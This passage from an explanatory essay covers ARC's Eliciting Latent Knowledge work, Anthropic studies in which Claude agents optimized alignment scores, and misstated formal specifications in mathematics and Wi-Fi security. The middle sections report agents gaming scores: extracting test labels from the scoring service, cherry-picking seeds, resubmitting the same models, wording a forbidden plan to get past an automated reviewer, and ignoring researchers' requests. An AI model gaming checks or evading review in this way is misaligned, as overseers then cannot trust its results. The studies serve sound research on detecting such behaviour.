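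Obfuscation also defeats two entries that tried to repair the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. The bad reporter had escaped that penalty by checking which predictor it was attached to. The entries proposed also penalizing any reporter that someone could easily turn into one that works with many predictors, since deleting the check would do this. But if the reporter is obfuscated, nobody can find the check to delete it. Both entries received honorable mentions.

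### Keeping an honest reporter honest

Other winners proposed training a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors. For a very simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. If each predictor differs only slightly from the one before, adjusting an honest reporter might always be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. ARC compares this to the common view in machine learning that a model trained to be honest early will stay honest because later updates are small.

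The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a completely new prediction method and gradually relies on it more. The honest reporter would need a whole new translator for this method, even while the method has little influence. Adding a human simulator for the new method could be simpler. The final reporter would then report the truth about some things and what people would believe about others, depending on how the predictor stored the information.

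### Whether the worst case matters

ARC accepts that these situations may never arise in practice. An engineer might reasonably prefer to know how often a method works, and a method that fails only against a scrambled reporter could be good enough. Christiano and colleagues answer that a method might work until AI reaches human level and fail soon after, leaving too little time to find another. They also think that studying simplified cases on paper is faster than running experiments.

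Another reply is that nobody can measure the average case directly. To learn how often a training method produces a direct translator, researchers would need questions on which the two reporters disagree, and people answer those questions wrongly. A high score on the questions people can check is equally good evidence for either reporter.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of this. Suppose engineers train an AI to judge whether code is correct, and every training label is right. The AI might learn to recognize correct code or to predict what the engineers would say, and the two would differ only on code with faults the engineers would miss. The theorem covers any training method that doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training. If the people or systems giving feedback never err in training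 but would err elsewhere, the method may produce an agent that simulates their judgement instead of an honest one. If they make mistakes in training that the agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally will simulate their judgement.

The result for perfect feedback has the same limitation as the theorems about CCS, because it shows that training may find the bad agent but not how likely this is. It also doesn't rule out the contest's proposals, which tried to separate equally successful reporters by penalizing how they worked.

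Researchers can test elicitation methods on cases where they know the truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) provides 12 datasets and a set of models fine-tuned to make systematic errors. Such tests can show that a method fails, and passing them is some evidence that it works. But a method that passes could still fail on a model that has come to mislead people in some other way.

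These arguments show that good test scores can't establish that a reporter is honest, but not that a proposal with a known counterexample would usually fail. The contest produced no evidence on that question, because its entries were written proposals and nobody tested them by training a reporter. ARC expected one of the bad reporters to be rarer in practice than in its argument. Discussing proposals that compress the predictor's state, it said the best compression would probably use something like direct translation in some places.

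### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Christiano estimated that there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. ARC has not announced a solution, and its research has moved to a different problem. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says that ELK made sense philosophically but was hard to connect to experiments on current models.

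The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the new goal of estimating a network's behavior more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, finding one catastrophe by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ tests. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million tests in total, and multiply the results.

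ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, also had a degenerate solution at first. The original version was that every network has a short explanation from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing in the same time. But the explanation could state the average, and the algorithm could copy it. ARC pointed out this loophole itself and changed the statement. The algorithm must now estimate the average for a randomly chosen context, and there can be far too many contexts for a short explanation to list every answer. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not yet formally defined but which roughly means that the algorithm deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

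By 2026, the part of the agenda closest to the vault problem was mechanistic anomaly detection, a proposed tool for telling when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, such as a video that shows a diamond because of a screen. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account, says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold. The obfuscation problem from the contest is still important, because if scrambled weights could hide what a network does, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each structure as it forms.

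Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be right, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The second, which he thinks is less likely than not, is that finding explanations for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

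The Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched another contest in 2026, this time with a numerical score. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest for algorithms that estimate the average output of networks with random weights. The algorithm with the smallest error within a limit on computation wins, and the later rounds have at least $100,000 in prizes. ARC describes its earlier prizes as either more pedagogical or less central to its research. It encourages entrants to use language models, but warns that the program for counting computation is "definitely hackable", for example by changing the counts held in memory. It is also unsure whether it will learn anything general from strong entries written mainly by language models.

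## AI researchers given a score to raise

ARC expects people to use language models in its 2026 contest. In two Anthropic studies from the same year, AI agents did the research by themselves. The researchers gave the agents an alignment problem with a score and let them look for ways to raise the score. The problem in the April study was how a weak model can train a stronger one, and in the August study it was how to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception.

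### Weak teachers and strong students

Training a model on people's ratings works only if people can recognize a good answer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, considered a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People couldn't tell whether the code was safe to run, or whether the model was describing it honestly. The team, at OpenAI, had no such model to study, so it used an analogy in which a small model takes the place of the people and a larger one takes the place of the superhuman AI:

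1. Train the small model, the teacher, on correct labels, then have it label new examples. It makes many mistakes.
2. Train the large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best that the student could be expected to do.

The student might simply copy the teacher's mistakes. But it may already know enough to do the task well, and then the teacher's labels only have to show it which task to do. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how far this happens:

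PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, the ceiling model 80 per cent and the student 70 per cent, PGR is (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student scores 0 if it only matches its teacher, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and below 0 if it does worse than its teacher. When the team trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, PGR on language tasks was typically about 0.5. Adding a training term that encouraged the student to be confident in its own predictions raised PGR to nearly 0.8.

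Burns and colleagues named two ways their experiment might be easier than the real problem. A future model will probably know in detail how people think, so it could easily learn to imitate human mistakes, as the human simulator does in the vault problem. Today's large models are less likely to have learned what mistakes a particular small model makes. They were also trained on a great deal of text by people who can do the experiment's tasks, whereas superhuman knowledge may not appear in any training text. For either reason, a method could reach a PGR of 1 in the experiment and still fail on the real problem.

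PGR also cannot be calculated in the situation it represents, because the ceiling requires correct labels, and nobody would have those for questions beyond human ability.

### Nine agents and 800 hours

Wen and colleagues used two open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The models had to judge which of two chat replies was better, or whether a math solution or a piece of code was correct. The main experiment used the chat data.

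Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in separate sandboxes. They could post findings on a shared forum, exchange code and submit predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR score. The researchers removed the correct labels from the sandboxes. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. In a separate run without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress.

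Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat data, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. With the teacher and ceiling from the example above, that improvement would raise the student's accuracy from 64.6 to 79.4 per cent.

Several of the agents' methods did combine the teacher's labels with what the student already knew. One that scored 0.93 trained a CCS probe on the student's activations and gave more weight to examples where the probe and the teacher agreed. It also used the teacher's labels to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "better", which CCS leaves open. Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how reliable the teacher was on different kinds of example and relied more on the student's own preferences where the teacher seemed unreliable.

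### Raising PGR without the teacher

On mathematics and coding, the agents found ways to score well that used neither the teacher's labels nor the student's knowledge. The researchers had tried to prevent this. Among other things, they included equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty would not predict correctness. They also collected programs from many language models, so that no single model's style would dominate. The agents grouped the programs by which model seemed to have written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct ones. They also wrote and ran tests to see which programs were correct. On mathematics, an agent picked the most common answer to each problem.

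These predictions were often right. PGR depends only on three accuracies, not on how the student reached its answers, so running a program can raise it as much as learning from a weak teacher can. Running the programs is a good way to find out which ones work, but the researchers wanted a way to supervise a model on questions that nobody can settle by running a test.

The agents also took advantage of luck. Training depends partly on a random starting value, called a seed, so the same method scores differently from run to run. Suppose a method has an average PGR of 0.50 and its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. An agent that tries 20 seeds and keeps the best can expect a score of about 0.59, though the method has not improved. In the extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, picked the best model, used it to train the next generation of models and repeated the process.

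Agents also extracted some of the test labels from the scoring service. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they changed the set-up to block one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

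The usual way to expose a shortcut is to test on different data, and Wen and colleagues had set some aside, including competition mathematics and harder programming problems. But the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on this data because it contained the same patterns.

Even when the agents used the scoring service honestly, each score gave them some evidence about whether their method worked, because the service calculated it from the correct labels. People overseeing a superhuman model would have to choose a method without that feedback. The OpenAI team had also checked its methods against correct labels many times, but it kept its largest model and about half of its language tasks out of that process.

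### Moving the methods elsewhere

To find out whether the methods worked outside the chat data, the researchers applied two of them to mathematics and coding. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was about double the best result from the methods that people had tuned. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but did worse on coding than its weak teacher. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

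The score of 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence than the 0.97 on chat data, because the agents developed the method on chat data and could not fit it to mathematics. The gap between 0.94 and 0.47 also shows how much a method's score can depend on the task.

The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 with the method that estimates the teacher's reliability, using Anthropic's own training system and data about which chat replies people found helpful. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They traced the problem to the model's preferences between replies, which were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked the model only for a one-word choice and thought that letting it reason first might work better. They did not report a production trial of the method that scored 0.97.

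Wen and colleagues concluded that agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they are given. They recommended giving agents several datasets and testing the results on new ones.

### Ten failures and a stricter score

The August study, by Chen and colleagues, followed that advice. Two of its three researchers had worked on the April study. They chose ten failures that already had public benchmarks and had agents work on each one separately. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent went through the following steps for every method:

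1. It read a survey of published methods and the results that other agents had posted, then chose an idea.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method, before there were any results to explain.
3. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and blocked the method if it used benchmark data or took training examples from a larger model.
4. The approved code trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
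5. A separate program tested the trained model and posted its score on a leaderboard.

The score starts from the share of the gap that a method closes on each benchmark. If the untrained model scores 0.4, the trained model 0.7 and a perfect model 1, the method closes (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.5 of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the shares. For three benchmarks, that means multiplying the three shares together and taking the cube root. If a method fails to improve any one of them, the whole score is zero. The following shares are made up to show the effect:

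| Method | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Barely improves C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Improves all equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An ordinary average would rank the most even method last, while the geometric mean ranks it first.

The researchers also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents by storing it under a user account that the agents' processes could not read. Some hidden benchmarks were quite different from the visible ones. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the text it is processing, the hidden test gave the model tools to use. Others were more similar. The hidden test for power seeking used new text-based games from the same collection as the visible test.

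### How much of the gap the agents closed

These are the shares that the best methods closed on the visible benchmarks, as reported by Chen and colleagues:

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
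| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in its data | 79% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
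| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |

For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. For each failure, the researchers then picked the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark. Because they had used the benchmark to make this choice, they no longer treated it as a fully independent test. The gains remained when they used the chosen methods to train models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

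Their independent test was a set of audits with a tool called Petri. In each audit, one AI invents a new scenario to provoke the failure and talks to the model for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods made the models safer for almost every failure and conversation length.

For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, with higher ratings meaning worse behavior. On deception, the untrained model was rated 7.5, a method near the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, in the same order. Methods near the middle of the leaderboard therefore achieved most of the improvement seen in the audits, although four methods per failure are too few to show whether further gains stop or just slow down. A method near the bottom of the deception leaderboard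 was rated 8.1, significantly worse than no training, despite a positive benchmark score.

The check on general ability allowed fairly large drops. It used three tests, covering general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and rejected a method only if the trained model did clearly worse than the original. Because the samples were small, a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count. All ten reported methods passed, although all of them lowered scores for following instructions, half of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The method against reward hacking also lowered the school mathematics score by 10 points.

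### The comparison with human researchers

The team also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods. Each had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The team implemented the ideas and tested them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10 per cent of the gap, compared with 67 per cent for the agents. For sycophancy, it closed 12 per cent, compared with 26 per cent.

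People had only one attempt, so they couldn't see a score and try again. Each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefited from some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, so the agents had only a low human score to beat. The researchers say that this isn't a direct comparison, and that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources.

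Anthropic's summary of the August study reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and people closed 20 per cent. The agents' figure is the average of their best results over several runs, while the human figure is the average of all six proposals. The summary also reports that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

The experiment is better evidence about the value of repeated attempts than about the quality of ideas. In another test, 30 runs that started from human ideas did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

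### What happens with a single benchmark

To test whether the main safeguard mattered, the researchers removed it and had a team of agents reduce prompt injection using only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9 and 2.0 per cent on two other prompt injection benchmarks, so it made the model worse on one and hardly changed it on the other. The agents had met the problem statement, but the model was no better at resisting planted instructions in general.

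A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave the same result. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3 per cent of the gap on one benchmark, 24.2 per cent on another and 79.2 per cent on the third. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on the measures the team had not optimized, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams.

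This is the strongest evidence in either study for using several benchmarks, because the researchers deliberately changed the problem statement and observed the effect. The agents and the model stayed the same in the jailbreak experiment, and the result doesn't depend on the agents having cheated. Improving a single benchmark was easier than improving the behaviour it was meant to measure.

The jailbreak experiment also had an obvious degenerate solution, a model that refuses nearly everything. The researchers used a separate check to reject methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1 per cent of the gap and the accepted ones closed 28.6 per cent. On another, the figures were 95.2 and 43.1 per cent. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58 per cent.

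### Optimizing ten failures together

A method that fixes one failure might cause another, so the researchers also had agents work on ten failures together. Twelve agents spent a week improving a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve did the same with a model of 72 billion. Running 30 to 50 benchmarks on every attempt would have been slow, so the score came from Petri audits instead.

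The geometric mean no longer worked because the untrained models already behaved well on most of the ten measures, leaving little room for improvement, and one unchanged measure would have reduced the score to zero. The new score was the geometric mean over the measures that improved, multiplied by the share of measures that improved. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on one measure and changed nothing else would score 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

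In the 32-billion run, the best accepted method scored 21.61 out of 100. The highest-scoring method reached 48.02 and was safer on nine of the ten measures, but it failed the researchers' check because it refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal caused 69 of the 73 rejections. The best accepted method passed this check with no margin. Agents that search for the highest score a check permits are likely to finish close to its limit, so their results may well include whatever the check tolerates.

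In an early trial on a model closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Here, too, the agent was optimizing the Petri score, whereas in the main experiments the Petri audits were an independent test of methods developed on benchmarks. The 65 per cent is therefore weaker evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere.

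### Attempts to cheat

The researchers used AI monitors to read the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and confirmed attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model because random variation might raise its score. Other agents made training data that imitated a benchmark, or worded a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. Only one attempt reached the top three on a leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating.

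The 2.4 per cent includes only what the monitors found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the misbehaviour, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down its intentions when it misbehaves. Anthropic warns that future models might not.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026), by Arcadia Impact's alignment team, reports similar behaviour. In each run, four to six Claude agents submitted a couple of hundred results over about 16 hours. The researcher in charge of one run thought all the agents had done useful work. But when the team paused individual agents and asked about their goals, one said it was submitting near-identical entries because only its best score would count.

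In another run, the agents wrote an essay that AI judges scored. The agents discovered that the judges gave the same text different marks, so they kept resubmitting it, and after about 150 submissions the essay had barely changed. They went back to this even after the researchers asked them to try something new. The researchers acknowledge that they had told the agents which conclusion to argue for, which may have suggested that honesty didn't matter.

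In the most successful run, the agents had to plant a backdoor in a model and make it survive further training. Their scores reached the maximum immediately, which made the score useless, so they invented harder tests and eventually found a method that worked. A repeat run went much the same way. Arcadia's researchers think the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could no longer pursue the score. This is only one task run twice and may not be typical, but it suggests that some agents can work out a task's purpose and will act on it when they can't raise their score any further.

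### What the stricter statement gained

| | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Agents submit | Predictions for the test questions | A trained model |
| Score | PGR on one dataset | Geometric mean over three to five benchmarks |
| Policing | Researchers disqualified entries that used tricks | A monitor approved the code before training, and others looked for cheating afterwards |
| Further tests | Two other datasets and one production trial | A hidden benchmark, audits and larger models |

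Asking for a trained model prevents several of the April shortcuts because the agents never see the test questions. They can't run the programs in them, look for patterns among the answers or use the scoring service to recover the labels. Requiring progress on several benchmarks makes a trick that works on only one of them nearly worthless. Neither change stops agents from benefiting from luck, which is why repeated submissions were the most common form of cheating in August.

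Part of the improvement came from asking an easier question. The April score stood for a situation where nobody knows the right answers, so the result is useful for safety only if that analogy holds. The August study dealt with failures that people can already recognize and test for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose them partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that errors could go unnoticed when agents do research that people struggle to judge. A model that gives in less often to mistaken users is useful even without the analogy.

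The paper's wording also became narrower, which brings its claims closer to what the scores measured. Its original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, became *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen and colleagues previously described the methods as "preserving general capability" and now write "largely preserving". They also now describe the benchmarks as chosen in advance instead of calling them objective.

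Neither study tests the hardest part of the problem, which is whether a method would work on a model that knows more than anyone who could check it. Every test in the August study relied on a known answer or on a judge able to recognize bad behaviour, and the scoring service in the April study always had the correct labels. The August researchers list other gaps. They did not test whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks, and their ability check covered only three skills. Some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, so agents would have no score to raise. Others may appear only when a model works by itself for days, so an agent that can try a new method every half hour on a short test would wait much longer to learn whether it had fixed them.

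## Whether a statement can be checked against its purpose in advance

In both Anthropic studies, researchers wrote the scores first and discovered many of the scores' flaws by watching what the agents did. Finding such flaws before anyone starts would save work and sometimes be safer. Alignment researchers have little practice at this, but mathematicians who use proof-checking software and cryptographers who prove protocols secure have written formal statements for decades. Their record gives some idea of how often a careful statement misses its intended meaning, and how long the error takes to surface.

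### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker such as Lean spares people from reading a proof, however long, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

Researchers have measured AI provers since 2021 on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems from textbooks and competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each problem has an English version and a formal one. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the two versions of every problem by hand, found mismatches in more than half, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. About 40 per cent of the formal statements contained an error, and most of these errors made the problem easier.

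| Fault in the formal statement | Test problems (244) | Validation problems (244) |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 40 | 48 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 36 |
| Impossible to prove | 13 | 3 |

A simplified statement might include a helpful assumption that the competitors never had. An excessively simplified one has a substantially different goal.

In a 1983 Olympiad problem, competitors had to prove that an expression involving the sides of a triangle is never negative and determine when it equals zero. The formal version left out the second part. The prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved that version but failed when the auditors restored the missing part. The auditors concede that one could defend the original formal wording, so even here, whether the two versions are mismatched is partly a matter of opinion.

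Another problem is to find the largest possible value of A·M·C + A·M + M·C + A·C when A, M and C are whole numbers that add up to 12. The answer is 112, reached when all three are 4. The formal statement required only a proof that the expression never exceeds 112, not that some choice of numbers reaches it. Such a proof doesn't show that 112 is the largest value, since the expression never exceeds 1,000 either.

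Errors that make a formal statement false are easier to notice than errors that make it too easy. One problem about cube roots became false in Lean because Lean's power function treats negative numbers differently from school mathematics. The auditors proved in Lean that the statement fails for a negative number. Every prover fails on a false statement, which gives people a reason to look at it. Another team had already repaired five unprovable statements before the audit. A statement that is too easy raises provers' scores instead. The prover Goedel-Prover-SFT solved 33 of the 45 excessively simplified test problems in their original form, and 13 after the auditors corrected them.

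The auditors also tested a full pipeline, in which one AI translates the English problem into Lean and another proves the result. On the original test problems, the best combination produced a valid proof for 77.5 per cent, or 49.2 per cent when the auditors gave no credit for proofs of oversimplified problems. This second figure rose to 69.7 per cent on a corrected version of the benchmark that still gave the answers. It rose even though the corrected problems were harder, because more of the proofs matched the problem.

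### Using AI to check the translation

An AI could also compare the two versions, and developers of translation systems had relied on this. One system, Herald, had a reported accuracy of 97 per cent when an AI judged its translations, but Lean experts who read them accepted about 66 per cent.

Whether the AI judge is stricter than the experts seems to depend on the number of attempts. With a single attempt per problem, the judge was often stricter. For example, it accepted 58.6 per cent of another system's test translations, while the experts accepted 88.1 per cent. With up to 128 attempts, the judge accepted 98.4 per cent and the experts 90.6 per cent. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that more attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge accepts 3 per cent of bad translations, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 128 bad translations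 is 1 − 0.97¹²⁸, or about 98 per cent. A check that works on one statement can therefore fail when a system keeps trying until something passes, as the agents did when they resubmitted the same model.

The task is still difficult for newer models. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies statements whose meaning depends on the surrounding text. In one linear algebra textbook, F stands for either the real or the complex numbers, as the author explains well before the theorem in question. An expert-curated benchmark included a Lean version of the theorem that covered only the complex numbers, so even a correct proof of it would leave out the real numbers. The experts who later revised the benchmark judged this version unfaithful and replaced it.

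The researchers collected 460 pairs of informal and formal statements and supplied the context needed to interpret them. Four people with research experience in Lean spent about eight person-months linking each phrase to its counterpart and marking whether the two agreed. At 160 hours a month, that is two to three hours per pair. A second person then reviewed every pair. The final annotations overlapped with the first versions by 81.9 per cent, so the reviewers changed a fair amount of careful expert work.

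The team scored eight AI models by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of reported defects that are real, and recall is the share of real defects that the model reports:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a set of statements has 10 defects, and a model reports 8, of which 6 are real. Its precision is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, its recall is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, and its F1 is (2 × 0.75 × 0.6) ÷ (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67. A model that reported 100 passages, including all 10 defects, would have a recall of 1 but an F1 of only 0.18. In this study, a model earned partial credit when the passage it marked partly overlapped with the defect.

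GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 on defects, at 47.8 per cent. A model loses credit on this measure for marking too broad a passage, even if it has spotted the right problem. But Astra found every defect in only 34.3 per cent of the faulty statements, and in 4.5 per cent of those with two or more defects. An author who corrected the defects it reported would often still have a faulty statement.

A separate set of items had their informal context removed. In 85 of these, the formal version was faithful on one reasonable reading of the remaining text and unfaithful on another, so nobody could tell whether it was right. The best model recognized about 24 of these 85 cases (28.2 per cent). In many of the others, models gave a definite verdict that the text didn't support. This is a serious weakness in a reviewer, because an author who forgets to explain an assumption is unlikely to notice the gap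 without help.

### Open problems that were easier than intended

Comparing a formal statement with its source can't catch an error in the source. Thomas Bloom's website ErdosProblems.com lists more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of problem 124 by itself. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked a forum for Lean users whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, replied that before anyone got too excited, somebody who cared about Erdős's problems should confirm that the statement was correct.

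A few hours later, Bloom explained that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem, and Aristotle had correctly proved the easier one. The proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version, which came from the original 1996 paper. In two later problem collections, Erdős left out a condition, and without it the problem follows from a known result. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the problem, though he called this pure speculation. Nobody seems to have noticed for 28 years, probably because few people had tried to solve it.

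An experiment by Google DeepMind shows how common this is. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave an AI agent the 700 problems that the website then listed as open. The agent checked its own answers and returned 212 that might be correct. Mathematicians graded them:

| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, and addressed the intended problem | 13 |
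| Correct, but missed the intended problem | 50 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 missed what Erdős meant, often because the agent had read the problem in a way that made it trivial. Usually a technical term had more than one accepted meaning, and nobody had given the agent the website's explanation of which one it uses. In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had written the problem down incorrectly.

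Number 75 was the hardest of these to diagnose. It concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines, coloured so that joined points have different colours. Roughly, it asks whether a graph can need uncountably many colours even though every large finite piece contains a big group of points with no lines between them. The agent found a correct answer by applying a theorem from 2020. The website's wording exactly matched one of Erdős's papers, but there he had left out a limit on the number of points in the graph that he had included in two others. Without the limit, a solver can use a much bigger graph, and another of the company's models did so when it proved a stronger version. The team learned of the omission only after consulting outside experts.

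For Feng, Trinh and colleagues, the longest and hardest step was finding out whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the intended question. They point out that formal verification can't help with either. They had expected checking the proofs to be the hard part.

Reviewing statements in advance is possible on a small scale. Epoch AI, a research group, built a benchmark from 68 of Erdős's open conjectures, in which a model succeeds by proving either the conjecture or its negation. A misstated conjecture could therefore earn a model credit if the error made it too easy to prove or made it false. A public library already had formal versions of most of the conjectures. Epoch AI automatically generated formal statements for 17 that had none, and Bloom reviewed each one. This review is a good safeguard, but it relies on one person who knows the problems unusually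 well.

Joseph Myers suggested a test that takes less effort in the forum thread that Nguyễn started. An AI could attempt every problem in the library, and its developers could report the misstated problems it exposed along with its successes and failures. A surprisingly short proof of a famous problem is a good reason to reread the statement. The test can't find mistakes that leave a problem difficult, as the one in number 75 did.

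### A Wi-Fi protocol with two sound proofs

Security researchers know more precisely what a protocol is for, but they too have proved the wrong things. The WPA2 standard protects most Wi-Fi networks in two stages. A device and a router first exchange four messages, the four-way handshake, to confirm each other's identity and agree on a fresh key. They then encrypt their data with that key. Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that researchers had proved that the negotiated key stays secret and, separately, that the encryption protocol is secure. In over a decade, the only attack anyone had found was guessing the password.

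The encryption works by combining the key with a number called a nonce to produce a stream of digits, and then combining this stream with the message. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that such a cipher is vulnerable if anyone uses the same key and nonce twice. Suppose a device encrypts two messages with the same stream, 1011, by writing 1 wherever the digits differ and 0 where they match:

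- Message 0110 becomes 1101.
- Message 0011 becomes 1000.

An eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted messages in the same way gets 0101. The stream cancels out, so this is also what the two original messages give when combined. If the eavesdropper correctly guesses that the first message was 0110, they can combine it with 0101 to get the second, 0011, without learning the key.

Devices normally avoid this by increasing the nonce with each transmission. Vanhoef's attack, known as KRACK, makes a device start again:

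1. The device receives the third handshake message, installs the key, sets its nonce to the starting value and sends the fourth message.
2. The attacker, who is within radio range, blocks the fourth message.
3. The router gets no reply, so it sends the third message again.
4. The device installs the same key a second time and resets the nonce. It then encrypts new data with nonces it has already used.

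Vanhoef and his co-author, Frank Piessens, said their attack did not violate the properties that others had already proved. The attacker never learns the key, and the device and router have correctly identified each other, so the result about the handshake still holds. The result about encryption assumes that a nonce is never reused with the same key, but a device under attack reuses one. Neither result required the device to install each key only once. People wanted private Wi-Fi traffic, which depended on the handshake and encryption being secure together, and nobody had proved that.

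After the attack, researchers built a formal model of WPA2 in which an attacker can exploit reused nonces. They found the attacks in the model when it lacked the countermeasures that manufacturers had adopted, and proved that the keys stay secret when it included them. The work took about 12 person-months, much of it spent understanding the standard. Such a check is therefore possible, but researchers first had to learn from the attack that the older models had left out this weakness.

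### Crisp and fuzzy work in alignment

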